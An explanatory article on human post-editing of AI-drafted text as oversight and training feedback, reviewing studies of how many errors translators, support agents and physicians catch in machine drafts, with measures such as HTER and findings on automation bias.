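# Human post-editing of AI drafts as oversight and as training feedback

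## What is post-editing, and in what sense is it oversight?

In post-editing, a person corrects a machine-made draft before anyone uses it. The term comes from translation, where the practice is about as old as machine translation. Post-editing is now also done in customer service, medicine and programming, where an AI system drafts a reply, a clinical note or a piece of code, and a worker reads it, changes what is wrong and passes it on.

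A customer asks an online shop how long she has to return a pair of shoes, and an AI system drafts the answer: "You can get a refund within 60 days of delivery." The shop only gives refunds within 30 days. A support worker notices the error, changes 60 to 30 and sends the reply.

That small correction does three things. It repairs the text, so the customer gets the right answer. It is part of deciding what may go out, because nothing reaches the customer until the worker presses send. It also shows that the model answered this question with 60 when the right number was 30.

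These functions can easily occur separately. A worker who polishes the greeting but overlooks the incorrect 60 has edited and approved the reply, and the mistake becomes an escaped error (one still there when the text is used). A worker who looks up the refund policy, finds a draft correct and sends it untouched has made a decision without repairing anything. If the shop's software overwrites the draft with the corrected reply, the customer is no worse off, but nobody can later tell what the model got wrong.

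Post-editing is oversight mainly because the worker decides whether a message goes to the customer. This oversight is narrow, since it covers one output at a time and leaves the model unchanged. The model may repeat the same error in its draft for the next customer who asks. A correction improves later drafts only if it reaches someone who can change the model, its instructions or the documents it draws on.

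### From "human partner" to expert in charge

O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, traces the "post" in post-editing to the slowness of early systems. A user sent a text off electronically and edited the translation once the system returned it. Nunes Vieira, Alonso and Bywood (2019), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, write that early researchers thought little of this arrangement and wanted machines to translate unaided. In 1951 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel conceded that texts needing high accuracy would require a "mixed" process, in which the machine had a "human partner". In some early articles, this partner did not even need to know the source language, because translators were scarce and people who could read only the target language would be easier to find.

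That last idea matters for oversight because someone who sees only the English version can fix clumsy grammar but can't tell when a smooth sentence has the wrong meaning. The support worker is in the same position if she can see the draft but not the refund policy, since "within 60 days" reads just as well as "within 30 days".

Translators distinguish between light and full post-editing. Light post-editing aims at "a merely comprehensible text", in the words of the international standard, and full post-editing at one comparable to human translation. Under guidelines from the Translation Automation User Society, an industry body, editors at both levels must make sure that the machine has not added or left out information, and should keep as much of its wording as possible. The guidelines also require correct grammar, terminology and formatting for full post-editing.

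The boundary between light and full post-editing is hard to apply in practice. O'Brien gives the example of a sentence in which teachers "could be training" to bring languages into "early learn settings". Changing "training" to "trained" and "learn" to "learning" corrects it. An editor following the light guidelines would probably make neither change, while the full guidelines require both, so if someone makes them in five seconds, it is unclear which kind of editing they have done. O'Brien adds that translators generally do not want to deliver work that is merely comprehensible, and that no client likes to admit having ordered it.

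A worker doing light post-editing may see an error and leave it alone, as instructed, so unchanged text is weak evidence that the worker thought it was good. The wrong refund period is a simpler case because it changes the meaning, so either level of editing should remove it.

### What the standard asks

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) set requirements for full post-editing by humans in ISO 18587, which covers light post-editing in an annex. The standard defines post-editing as involving three texts: the source, the machine output and the final version. The post-editor checks accuracy and comprehensibility, corrects errors and makes the text more readable. The final version must match the source in content and meet the terms agreed between the client and the translation company.

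The standard also restricts who may do this. A post-editor needs a degree in translation, another degree plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of full-time experience. The required competences include research skills and knowledge of the subject. Nunes Vieira and colleagues see these rules as a sign that the post-editor's role has changed from assisting with machine translation to being the expert in charge of a professional task.

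The standard covers all three functions of an edit, though most of it concerns repair. It splits the decision to release between two people, because a project manager must confirm that the work meets the specifications after the post-editor has finished. A clause on feedback covers information about errors, so that weaknesses in the translation system become known. The support worker usually has no project manager to check her work, and she submits her repairs and releases the text with the same click.

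Pressure to work quickly makes all this harder. In earlier work with Gisele de Almeida, O'Brien listed what makes a good post-editor. The list starts with the ability to find and fix problems, but it also includes meeting daily productivity expectations and resisting changes that are only a matter of preference.

ISO is rewriting its post-editing standard, ISO 18587, for newer kinds of draft. BSI's *BS ISO 18587* gives the revised scope as the post-editing of "non-human translation output". DIN (2026), the German standards body, has published a table of contents that includes an annex with entries on generative AI and large language models. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, an article for a British association of translation companies, reports that the revision keeps light and full post-editing but puts more weight on the customer's requirements and on assessing risk. The German comment period ran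 until 11 November 2026, and the 2017 edition is still the published version.

### Measuring an edit

The simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of character or word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final version. In O'Brien's character-based example, changing "He drinks" to "He is drinking" takes six operations: three insertions for "is" and a space, one substitution of "i" for "s", and two insertions for "n" and "g".

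Translation researchers mostly count in words and divide by length. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, introduced the measure now known as HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. In current use the formula is:

HTER = number of edits ÷ number of words in the corrected version

Moving a run of words to another place in the sentence also counts as one edit, regardless of the run's length or how far it moves. Snover and colleagues originally divided the number of edits by the average length of translations written beforehand, partly to stop "crafty annotators" from lowering the score by writing long corrections. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, divide by the length of the post-edited text, as the formula here does.

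The shop's draft has ten words, leaving punctuation aside:

- Draft: You can get a refund within 60 days of delivery.
- Correction: You can get a refund within 30 days of delivery.

One word differs. The edit distance is 1 and the HTER is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Now suppose that a colleague gets the same draft, dislikes its tone and never looks at the number:

- Rewrite: We will return your money until 60 days after delivery.

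Only "60", "days" and "delivery" remain from the draft. The colleague replaced the other seven words, so the edit distance is 7 and the HTER is 70%. By this measure the colleague changed the draft seven times as much, but the edited text still gives the customer the wrong period.

HTER counts every edit equally, even one that reverses the meaning of a sentence. Suppose a draft for a patient reads "You should take this medicine with any other painkiller", and the nurse inserts "not" after "should". That is one edit in a corrected sentence of ten words, so the score is again 10%, the same as for replacing "big" with "large" in a sentence of that length.

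Such cases also occur in real translations. In *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019), one sentence would cause trouble for a reader, though an editor could fix it by adding one word. Another example in the paper needed at least five word-level edits, even though readers would understand it easily. *MLQE-PE* (2020), a dataset that pairs post-edits with direct human ratings of quality, contains mismatches in both directions, although the two measures broadly agree on average for each language pair. HTER is thus a fair rough guide to how much work a translation system leaves for its editors, but a poor guide to how much harm the editing prevented. Researchers still use it to measure the amount of editing, and *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) applied it to compare how much translators and language-technology specialists changed.

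There are two more reasons to be careful with scores from real workplaces. Snover and colleagues coached their annotators to change as little as possible, and warned that scores come out much higher without this coaching. Working editors have their own preferences and time pressures, so a high score can reflect preference as much as error. HTER also compares only the draft and the final text, leaving out the edits made in between. An editor may rewrite a phrase several times before settling on it, so Sanchez-Torron and Koehn counted the actual insertions and deletions separately.

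The linguist Hans-Peter Krings divided post-editing effort into time, technical effort (typing) and cognitive effort (reading, comparing and deciding). Most checking is cognitive, so even keystroke records don't capture much of it. If a worker spends two minutes confirming that a draft is right, its HTER is zero, the same as if the worker had sent it unread.

### What remains of an edit afterwards

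How much anyone can learn from the refund correction depends on what the shop stores. There are four levels of record.

| What the shop keeps | What it holds after the correction | What someone can learn later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No copy of either text | Nothing about the model or the worker |
| The final version only | "…within 30 days…" | What an approved reply looks like, but not whether the model or the worker got the figure right |
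| The edit pair | "…within 60 days…" and "…within 30 days…", ideally with the customer's question and the documents the model had | What the worker changed, how often such changes occur and on which topics |
| The edit pair with a reason | Both texts and a note such as "wrong refund period" | Why the worker made the change, which separates errors from matters of taste |

If the shop keeps nothing, or only the final version, the correction is a silent edit, which reaches the customer but leaves no record of what the AI got wrong. A manager reading a month of sent replies would see correct refund periods but could not tell whether the model had written them or the support desk had fixed every one.

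The translation industry has long kept only the final version of a text. It stores each source sentence with its approved translation in a database called a translation memory, so the translator gets the corrected version back when the same sentence comes up again. But O'Brien points out that the machine translation system doesn't learn from the correction and will make the same error again outside that database. Adaptive systems address this complaint by adjusting to the translator's edits as the work goes on. Under ISO's standard, whether post-edited text goes into a translation memory depends on the company's processes and its clients' quality requirements.

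If only the final version is stored, a developer can still use it as an example of a good reply but can't compare it with the draft. The developer could try to recreate the draft by running the old question through the model again, but this requires the same model, instructions and documents, and even then the model may word its answer differently.

The reason for an edit adds information that is often missing from the two texts. The model may have invented the 60 days, or it may have copied them faithfully from an outdated help page. The edit pair looks identical in both cases, but in the second someone should fix the help page and leave the model alone. Storing the documents alongside the pair would show which of these happened, but not whether the colleague who wrote "We will return your money" was correcting a mistake or following a habit. Asking for reasons takes up the worker's time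 on every message, though, and a reason picked in haste from a menu may be of little use.

### Automation bias and complacency

None of this helps if the worker does not check the draft. Research on pilots, doctors and other users of automated systems has two overlapping terms for this problem.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking and judging for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, in which the machine's cue becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the worker reads "60 days" and sends the draft without checking. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not flag it. Suppose the shoes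 were on sale and the shop does not refund sale items. The draft does not mention this, and the worker does not add it, though they would have thought of it when writing from scratch.

The definition of omission fits alarms best, since a cockpit warning either sounds or doesn't. A drafted reply usually contains no warnings, so a worker who waits for one will miss whatever the draft leaves out. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* suggests a reason why text from language models may lead to commission errors in particular. When a recommendation is fluent and coherent, readers put less effort into forming another interpretation and are more likely to accept it uncritically.

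Automation complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives three conditions on which most definitions agree: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than some norm requires, and performs worse as a result. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) notes that researchers had typically treated complacency and automation bias separately, and proposes an explanation of both based on attention. The practical difference for post-editing is that bias can show in a single reply, whereas complacency concerns how a worker handles a long run of replies.

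Under the third condition, a worker who sends forty correct drafts unread has not yet been complacent in the strict sense, because nothing has gone wrong, even though she has stopped checking. The second condition is harder to apply than it looks because it requires a norm. Someone must have set how often a support worker should open the refund policy before anyone can say that she opened it too rarely.

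## How many errors do translators catch in machine drafts?

Researchers compare a machine draft with its source text, list the errors and check which remain after editing. The detection rate is the share of errors that the editor finds and corrects. In experiments where editors worked without extra help, it ranged from 44% for serious errors that researchers had planted to about 87% for ordinary errors in a short, non-technical text. The experiments differed so much in their editors, errors and counting methods that no single figure describes translators in general.

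The software differed too. Rule-based systems apply hand-written grammar rules and dictionaries. Statistical systems assemble a sentence from phrases that are common in existing translations, and the phrases often fit together awkwardly. Neural systems, which Google adopted in 2016, produce much smoother sentences, and those from large language models such as ChatGPT are smoother still.

### One text, two generations of software

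Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, ran the same task before and after Google switched from statistical to neural translation. In the first experiment, published in 2014, 43 students at Japanese universities edited a statistical draft of a 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs. In the second, 28 students with similar English proficiency edited a 2017 neural draft of the same passage. None of the students were majoring in translation.

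| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors left, average per student | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Correction rate | 77.7% | 68% |
| Range across students | 41–93% | 40–90% |

The edited neural text had fewer than half as many major errors as the edited statistical text, even though the students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural draft. The lower correction rate is weak evidence on its own. The neural draft had only ten major errors, so correcting one more raises a student's rate by ten percentage points, and Yamada reports in the conclusion that correction rates did not differ significantly.

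The detection rate can also fall when editors check just as well as before. Suppose a draft has 20 easy errors, of which an editor catches 18, and 10 hard ones, of which she catches 5. Her detection rate is 23 out of 30, or 77%. A better engine then makes only half of the easy errors. Working just as carefully, she catches 9 easy errors and 5 hard ones, which is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Something like this probably happened in Japan. Two sentences caused the most trouble in both experiments, while two others that were hard for the first group no longer caused problems in the neural draft. These rates can't show whether editors also pay less attention to better drafts.

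Both groups corrected less than 85% of the errors, the share that Yamada treats as a professional standard. Yamada's standard comes from a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes of editors correcting English–Italian translations. The students changed less of the neural draft than of the statistical one, but they didn't find it easier. On average, they rated the effort of editing the neural draft at 79% of the effort of translating from scratch, compared with 75% for the statistical draft, and this difference was also not significant.

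### Why a fluent error is harder to find

Fluent errors, like the shop's wrong refund period, read well, so the editor can find them only by comparing every sentence of the draft with the source. Garbled sentences are easier to find because she can notice them from the draft alone.

One example is the sentence that Yamada's second group of students got wrong most often. In the English, Gil Amelio, who ran Apple, "turned to NeXT Computer" after Apple had failed to deliver its own operating system. In the Japanese draft, he moved to NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. The Japanese sounded natural, and the meaning was plausible because executives do change jobs. The students edited this sentence less than average, and it accounted for 38% of all the errors they left.

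Another English sentence credited Jobs as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, but in the draft he "became a member". Students edited this sentence more than average, and some of them made Jobs an investor in the film. They had noticed a problem but couldn't use the source to correct it because they didn't know what "credited" meant there.

Professionals also missed errors of meaning when editing drafts from statistical translation systems. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn had nine professionals edit English–Spanish news texts to full human quality. The minor errors that remained were split about evenly between language and meaning, but nearly all the major ones were errors of meaning, mostly mistranslations. Comparin and Mendes likewise found that editing reduced language errors but left a relatively high number of accuracy errors.

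Sometimes the draft seems to lead the editor into a mistake. Picinini and Ueffing, in *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, examined about 15,000 words of eBay item descriptions, which a Microsoft statistical engine had translated into Portuguese and one translator had edited. After a second expert corrected the result, they counted 270 errors that the first editor had left in, or 18 per 1,000 words. From experience, they consider a translation high quality if it has no more than two per 1,000 words. In one error, "the bar" in "of benefit to the bar" meant lawyers but was translated as a place that serves drinks. In another, a "performance-conscious" photographer became one who had not lost consciousness. The second error is odd enough to stop a reader, so the fluency of the draft can't explain every error the editor missed.

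Picinini and Ueffing call these "bias errors" because they believe the editor read the draft and consciously accepted it. They tried to exclude passages that the editor had skipped or barely touched, so that the count would not include simple neglect. But the editor did not also translate the text without a draft, so some of the 270 errors may reflect gaps in knowledge and would have occurred anyway. The study also covers only one editor. When Picinini and Ueffing ran 22 of the problem sentences through Microsoft's newer neural engine, it translated 10 correctly.

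Knowing the subject seems to help editors catch errors. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, two groups edited the same French drafts of research abstracts about language technology, produced by three neural engines. A mixed group of four translators, linguists and students fixed 194 draft errors and left 131 untouched (60% fixed). Sixteen specialists in the field fixed 255 and left 68 (79% fixed). But the specialists were mostly editing their own papers, so they knew the terminology and exactly what each sentence was supposed to mean, an advantage few translators have.

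### Edits that were not needed

Editors also change wording that was already right. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, analysed every edit that five translation students made to a Finnish machine translation of a 385-word BBC text. The draft mixed sentences from rule-based, statistical and neural engines, and the students had instructions to do light post-editing, which leaves style alone. Of the 679 edits, 91% were correct, but 34% of the total were correct and unnecessary because the draft's wording was already acceptable. Many of these changed the word order, which is fairly free in Finnish, or deleted pronouns that are optional in Finnish.

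Leaving aside a few mixed cases, the students made 377 of 433 necessary corrections properly, which is the 87% at the top of the range given earlier. They missed 36 and got 20 wrong. They also introduced 36 errors through unnecessary edits. The student who edited the most words introduced the most errors this way, and the one who edited the fewest accounted for more than half of the missed corrections.

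De Almeida's (2013) thesis, a larger study that Koponen and Salmi cite, supports the same conclusion. The post-editors missed 11% to 15% of the essential changes, depending on the language, and introduced new errors in about 5% of cases. Between 16% and 25% of cases were matters of preference.

### Do better drafts give better final texts?

In Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's experiment, nine professional translators edited drafts from nine statistical engines, which the researchers had made progressively worse by repeatedly halving the training data. The researchers ranked the engines by BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Each extra BLEU point saved about 0.16 seconds per word, or 3% to 4% of the editing time.

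The worst engine also led to the worst final text. After editing, about one in four of its sentences fell below the quality threshold, compared with about one in nine for the best engine. But the cleanest final text came from the sixth-best engine. Only the difference between the sixth and ninth engines was statistically significant, so the experiment mainly shows that a very bad draft leads to a worse text even after editing.

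Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues repeated the test with 13 neural engines in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021). Fifteen professionals produced Czech versions of 99 lines of English news, legal, audit and technical text, and 17 others reviewed the results. Some of the 15 unknowingly edited a finished human translation instead of a machine draft, and others got only the English text.

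Editors made fewer changes to drafts from better engines, but engine quality had little relationship to editing time. Editing took between 4.1 and 8.3 seconds per word depending on the engine, while translating from scratch took 6.0. For six of the 13 engines, editing was slower on average than translating from scratch. An engine's BLEU score was also not significantly related to the severity of the errors that reviewers found in the final text.

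The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn deliberately used weak engines that differed in quality, whereas most of the Czech engines were good and close in quality. Editors also vary a lot, and only one edited each engine's version of a document, so a slow editor could easily make a good engine look bad.

In the review stage, the researchers included some unedited output from one of the best engines among the edited texts. Reviewers marked more serious errors in it than in the edited texts, but made about as few changes to it. Tamchyna, quoted in the trade publication Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*, suspects that they expected the translations to be correct already, although they had been warned in their instructions that some of the texts might be unedited machine output.

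### What highlighting suspected errors does

If fluent errors give no sign of themselves, software could add one. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with 42 professional translators, working from English into Italian and Dutch. A neural engine translated 64 documents, a mixture of social media posts and medical abstracts. Twenty-four of the translators did the main editing, with three per language in each of four groups:

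- One group saw the plain draft.
- Another saw highlights on the words that at least two of three earlier professionals had changed. This was meant as a best case, since no software is likely to match it.
- The third group's highlights came from an error detector that had been trained on human annotations.
- In the fourth group, highlights marked the places where the translation engine itself was uncertain, going by how much its word probabilities varied over ten slightly altered runs.

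The other 18 translators produced the best-case highlights or judged quality.

Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than twice as much text as those who did not. Part of this increase was a response to the highlights, because the translators with plain drafts had left many of the same words alone. Dutch translators who saw highlights edited about a third less, and concentrated on the highlighted words.

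Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 critical errors before the editing began, for example by swapping two numbers or removing a "not". The table gives the share of these that each group corrected, along with the major errors that independent translators found in a sample of the texts.

| | Major errors, Italian | Major errors, Dutch | Planted errors corrected, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | 55 | 39 | – |
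| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 | 44% |
| With highlights from earlier editors | 6 | 32 | 63% |
| With highlights from the trained detector | 28 | 30 | 60% |
| With highlights from engine uncertainty | 42 | 18 | 60% |

Professionals working from a plain draft missed more than half of the planted errors. Only one in six professionals corrected the swapped numbers, and half failed to restore the missing "not". The same people still removed roughly two thirds of the ordinary major errors in Italian and somewhat over a third in Dutch, net of any errors they added.

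Translators who had any of the three kinds of highlighting corrected more of the planted errors, but the results for ordinary errors are inconsistent. The best-case highlights did very well in Italian and worse than no highlights in Dutch. Each figure is based on only three translators, so one careful or careless person can shift it a lot. In one medical abstract, neither the earlier editors' highlights nor the trained detector's marked a wrong acronym, yet 58% and 25% of the translators in those two groups corrected it, compared with none of those who had no highlights. Something other than the highlights must explain that gap, and it may explain some of the others. Highlighting did not improve correction of the missing "not".

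Highlights also didn't reliably save time. With highlights, two thirds of the translators were slower on medical texts than in their own later work on plain drafts, some taking twice as long, while two thirds were faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to look up highlighted medical terms but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

Most translators rated the highlights, including the best-case ones, as reasonably accurate but not useful. One called them "more of an eye distraction", because often there was no mistake under them. Others noticed that the highlights missed errors, so they ignored them and checked each sentence anyway. Unless highlights catch nearly everything, an editor who is responsible for the whole text still has to read the unmarked parts against the source, so checking the highlights is extra work. The highlights also show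 only where a problem might be, not what it is. Despite the better results on planted errors, most of the translators didn't think the highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

### Professionals editing a language model's drafts

van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, ran a similar test on drafts from a language model, xTower, which has 13 billion parameters and specialises in translation. Eight professional translators, most with more than ten years' experience, edited news and medical texts from English into Dutch. Each of them worked in all four conditions, so differences between people matter less here than in the QE4PE study. The translators edited plain drafts, drafts with highlights from an error detector, drafts with highlights wherever the language model would correct itself, and drafts that also showed the model's proposed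 correction.

Each 200-word text contained two planted critical errors, such as a reversed negation or a serious omission. The translators corrected 62.5% of these errors in plain drafts, about 91% with either type of highlighting, and 84% with proposed corrections. Each figure is based on 32 chances to catch an error, so the drop from 91% to 84% could easily be random.

The improvement over plain drafts is large, but it overstates how much such tools would help in practice. The detector had found only 11 of the 16 planted errors and the language model 10, so the researchers added the missing highlights by hand, and the translators saw every critical error highlighted. The experiment shows that people usually fix a serious error when it is highlighted, and that these experienced translators overlooked more than a third of such errors without highlights.

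Neither speed nor overall quality improved in any condition, and an expert gave the edited texts similar scores throughout. Six of the eight translators thought the proposed corrections had made them faster, but the timing data show no average speedup. Five said highlights alone had made no difference to the errors they spotted.

Students have more trouble with drafts from language models. In Mihalache and Varela Salinas's *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, 20 translation students edited ChatGPT-4.5's Spanish version of a short German news item about inflation. The researchers recorded 67 errors in the drafts. Students corrected 37 of these, left 23 in place and replaced 7 with a different error. They also introduced 28 errors into correct passages and made 37 changes that didn't improve the text. After editing, 58 errors remained, only nine fewer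 than before. These figures cover only 12 of the students. The paper records no errors, corrections or other changes for the other eight.

Most of the errors that students left in the text read fluently. Students corrected three verb-tense errors and left nine. Spanish has two common past tenses where the German text used one, and a sentence with the wrong one can still read well. An editor has to check when the event happened to choose the right tense.

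### Pay and time pressure

None of these experiments varied pay or deadlines, so they provide little evidence of how either affects checking. There are reasons to expect an effect. Zouhar and colleagues note that clients usually pay for translation by the word. A translator paid this way earns nothing extra for spending five minutes confirming that a medical term is correct, or for checking the source before making an edit. In the QE4PE questionnaire, one translator wrote that post-editing is often poorly paid and leaves people less in touch with the text.

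Picinini and Ueffing name time pressure as one reason editors leave errors uncorrected, but they didn't test it. They found a stretch a little past the middle of their file where the editor had made hardly any changes and had left the editing unfinished. Time pressure could explain this, but so could boredom or an interruption.

Comparisons between translators suggest that speed alone is a poor guide to care. Neither Sarti and colleagues nor Sanchez-Torron and Koehn found a clear relationship between translators' speed and the quality of their work. In the Spanish experiment, the two fastest translators also had the most experience, and rarely left the editing window to look things up. The slowest left it over 100 times per text and scored about the same. But these translators chose their own pace, so the comparison can't show what happens when an agency gives one of them half the usual time.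 Yamada's students had a week for their assignment, and Yamada notes that a time limit might have changed the results.

### Compared with translating from scratch

People who translate from scratch also make errors, so a translator who misses a third of the serious errors in a machine draft may still produce an equally good text. Several studies have found that post-editing gives results at least as good as translating from scratch. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn list one earlier study that found comparable quality and five that found post-edited text better, all from before neural translation.

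In the newer Czech experiment, reviewers rated each error from 0 for neutral to 3 for critical, and the researchers added up the ratings and averaged them per sentence. Translations from scratch scored 0.61, the average across the experiment was 0.51, and edited drafts from the best-scoring engine scored 0.28. That engine's unedited output scored 0.83, so the editors seem to have removed about two thirds of the error severity. They spent 8.0 seconds per word on it, longer than for all but one of the other engines. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the scores depend on which editor got which document.

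Lesznyák (2026), in *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I*, compared two groups of trainees at the end of their second year. The 16 who post-edited made an average of 2.05 fluency errors, compared with 4.91 for the 11 who translated from scratch. They also made fewer accuracy errors (6.44 compared with 8.32), though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The draft helped most with fluency, where machines are strong. The post-editors still made about three times as many accuracy errors as fluency errors.

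## What happens when people edit AI-drafted replies to customers and patients?

A support worker or doctor has to check an AI-drafted reply against the refund policy or the patient's record, and against what the person asked, often while other people are waiting. This is less simple than checking a machine translation against its source text. Economists have studied AI-drafted customer replies on a very large scale, but they mostly measured speed and satisfaction, and the studies that count missed errors come from medicine.

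### Send, edit or ignore

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, describe how suggested replies work at Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers first talk to a chatbot, and a human support agent takes over if the chatbot doesn't solve the problem. Next to the chat, the agent sees two lines from a language model, which the customer can't see. One line names the likely problem, such as a delayed exchange, and the other proposes a next step, such as speeding up the exchange. The agent can send the text with one click, copy it into the chat and edit it before sending, or ignore it and write a new reply.

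For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave this assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents and withheld it from 3,045 others. All had been in the job for less than a year. When agents with the assistant used a suggestion, they usually sent it unchanged. They did so in 17.1% of their chats, edited a suggestion in 4.4%, and used none in the remaining 78.5%.

Agents sent suggestions unchanged steadily more often over the four weeks, while they edited them about as often as before. They may have come to trust the assistant, or they may just have got used to clicking the button. The logs can't show which, because sending a suggestion takes one click whether or not the agent has checked it. Agents took six to eight seconds on average to decide about a suggestion, which is long enough to read two lines but hardly long enough to look up a policy.

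### Novices gain and experts slip a little

The best-known study of such tools covers slower and more complicated work. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses about a large company's software. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, most of which the agent spent finding out what was wrong. 1,636 of the agents got an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documentation. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

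Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results after they got the assistant with the change in other agents' results over the same months. Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so the study was not randomised, apart from a small pilot. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and their chats became almost four minutes shorter. The share of problems they solved and customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

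Most of the gain went to the weaker and newer agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, and agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The most skilled fifth became no more productive overall. They solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

This complicates oversight. Beginners are often right to accept a suggestion, since it may well be better than what they would have written, but they are also the least able to tell when it is wrong. Experts know enough to notice, yet their work got slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the suggestions may distract top agents, or that following an adequate suggestion takes less effort than thinking of a better reply.

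On average, agents followed 38% of suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar, so the rate doesn't distinguish lightly edited suggestions from unedited ones, and it counts heavily rewritten suggestions as ignored. The rate rose over time, especially among agents who had followed few suggestions at first. The best agents increased their use as fast as everyone else, although they had little to gain and their chats helped train later versions of the model.

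Pay may partly explain this. Managers estimated that 20% to 40% of an agent's take-home pay came from bonuses, which depended on targets such as chats per hour and the share of problems solved. The agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25% in productivity, compared with 10% for those who followed the fewest. These groups may have differed in other ways, but agents who saw such gains around them had a reason not to spend long checking.

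There is also some evidence that the agents didn't just accept suggestions without thinking. When the assistant was down, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it. The improvement was mostly among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, so they had probably learned something from them. The estimates are rough because outages were rare, and a shorter chat isn't necessarily more accurate.

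Ni and colleagues report that access to the assistant at Alibaba raised customer ratings by an average of only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but the effect varied widely between agents. The fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings gained 0.81 points, while the highest-rated fifth lost 0.28. Customers of the top agents also came back with the same problem slightly more often. Ni and colleagues attribute this to divided attention, because top agents who used the assistant spent more time in other customers' chats before returning to the current one.

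I would expect some of this convergence even without AI.

After an unusually good or bad month, an agent will probably perform closer to their average in the next one. The regression tables show no adjustment for how untreated agents with the same earlier ratings changed. The lowest group's estimated gain of 0.81 is also almost identical to its raw improvement, from 2.18 to 2.98. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this return to average in their own data and found no strong sign of it.

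### Nobody has counted the wrong suggestions

Neither study measured how many wrong suggestions the agents caught, and no published study of customer service appears to have done so. The closest evidence is a comparison in an appendix to Ni and colleagues' paper. At the end of each chat, the agent must choose a category for the customer's problem, such as refund, exchange or repair. Ni and colleagues searched the assistant's text for keywords to infer its category. Agents used a suggestion in 22.8% of chats where the two categories matched, and in 19.1% where they did not.

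This does not measure how often agents caught errors. The shop's draft reply about returning shoes would count as a match because it is about refunds, even though its 60-day period is wrong. Some of the mismatches, such as "after-sales support", were vague rather than wrong. The gap between the two figures is small, so agents don't seem to have been very choosy about the topic of a suggestion, but it is hard to conclude more than that.

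Repeat contacts are another rough sign of bad answers. Customers came back with the same problem within three days after 38% of chats, and the assistant did not measurably change this rate on average. But the measure misses errors that customers discover later. For example, a customer wrongly told that she has 60 days to get a refund may not learn of the mistake until the shop refuses her request on day 45.

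Five months after the experiment, Alibaba surveyed agents who had used the assistant, and 834 replied. About 67% said they tended to follow it when they were busy, and only 9% when work was light. If their answers are accurate, agents relied on the assistant most when they had the least time to check its suggestions. In the experiment's logs, however, agents used suggestions slightly less often when they had more chats open.

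### Doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts

Many American patients can write to their doctor through a secure website called a patient portal. In some health systems, a language model now drafts the reply, and a doctor or nurse edits it before sending.

Biro and colleagues published a direct test of this kind of checking in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites took part in a simulation. Each of them got 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

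- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with each error, according to a digest by epocrates, a medical reference service. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts. On average, the physicians caught about one third of the faulty drafts, while professional translators caught 44% of the errors planted in plain drafts.

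Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft edited the text but left the error in. In a log that recorded only whether a draft had been edited, these physicians would have looked like careful checkers.

The ketoacidosis draft shows why such errors are hard to catch. It gave generic advice about stomach viruses, which would have been reasonable for a child who had one. Physicians had to go back to the parent's message and make the diagnosis themselves to see the problem, and Medical Economics reports that only five of the 20 flagged it. Most physicians also missed the misspelled medicine, even though that error was visible in the draft.

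In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% (15 people) thought they were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just let an error through.

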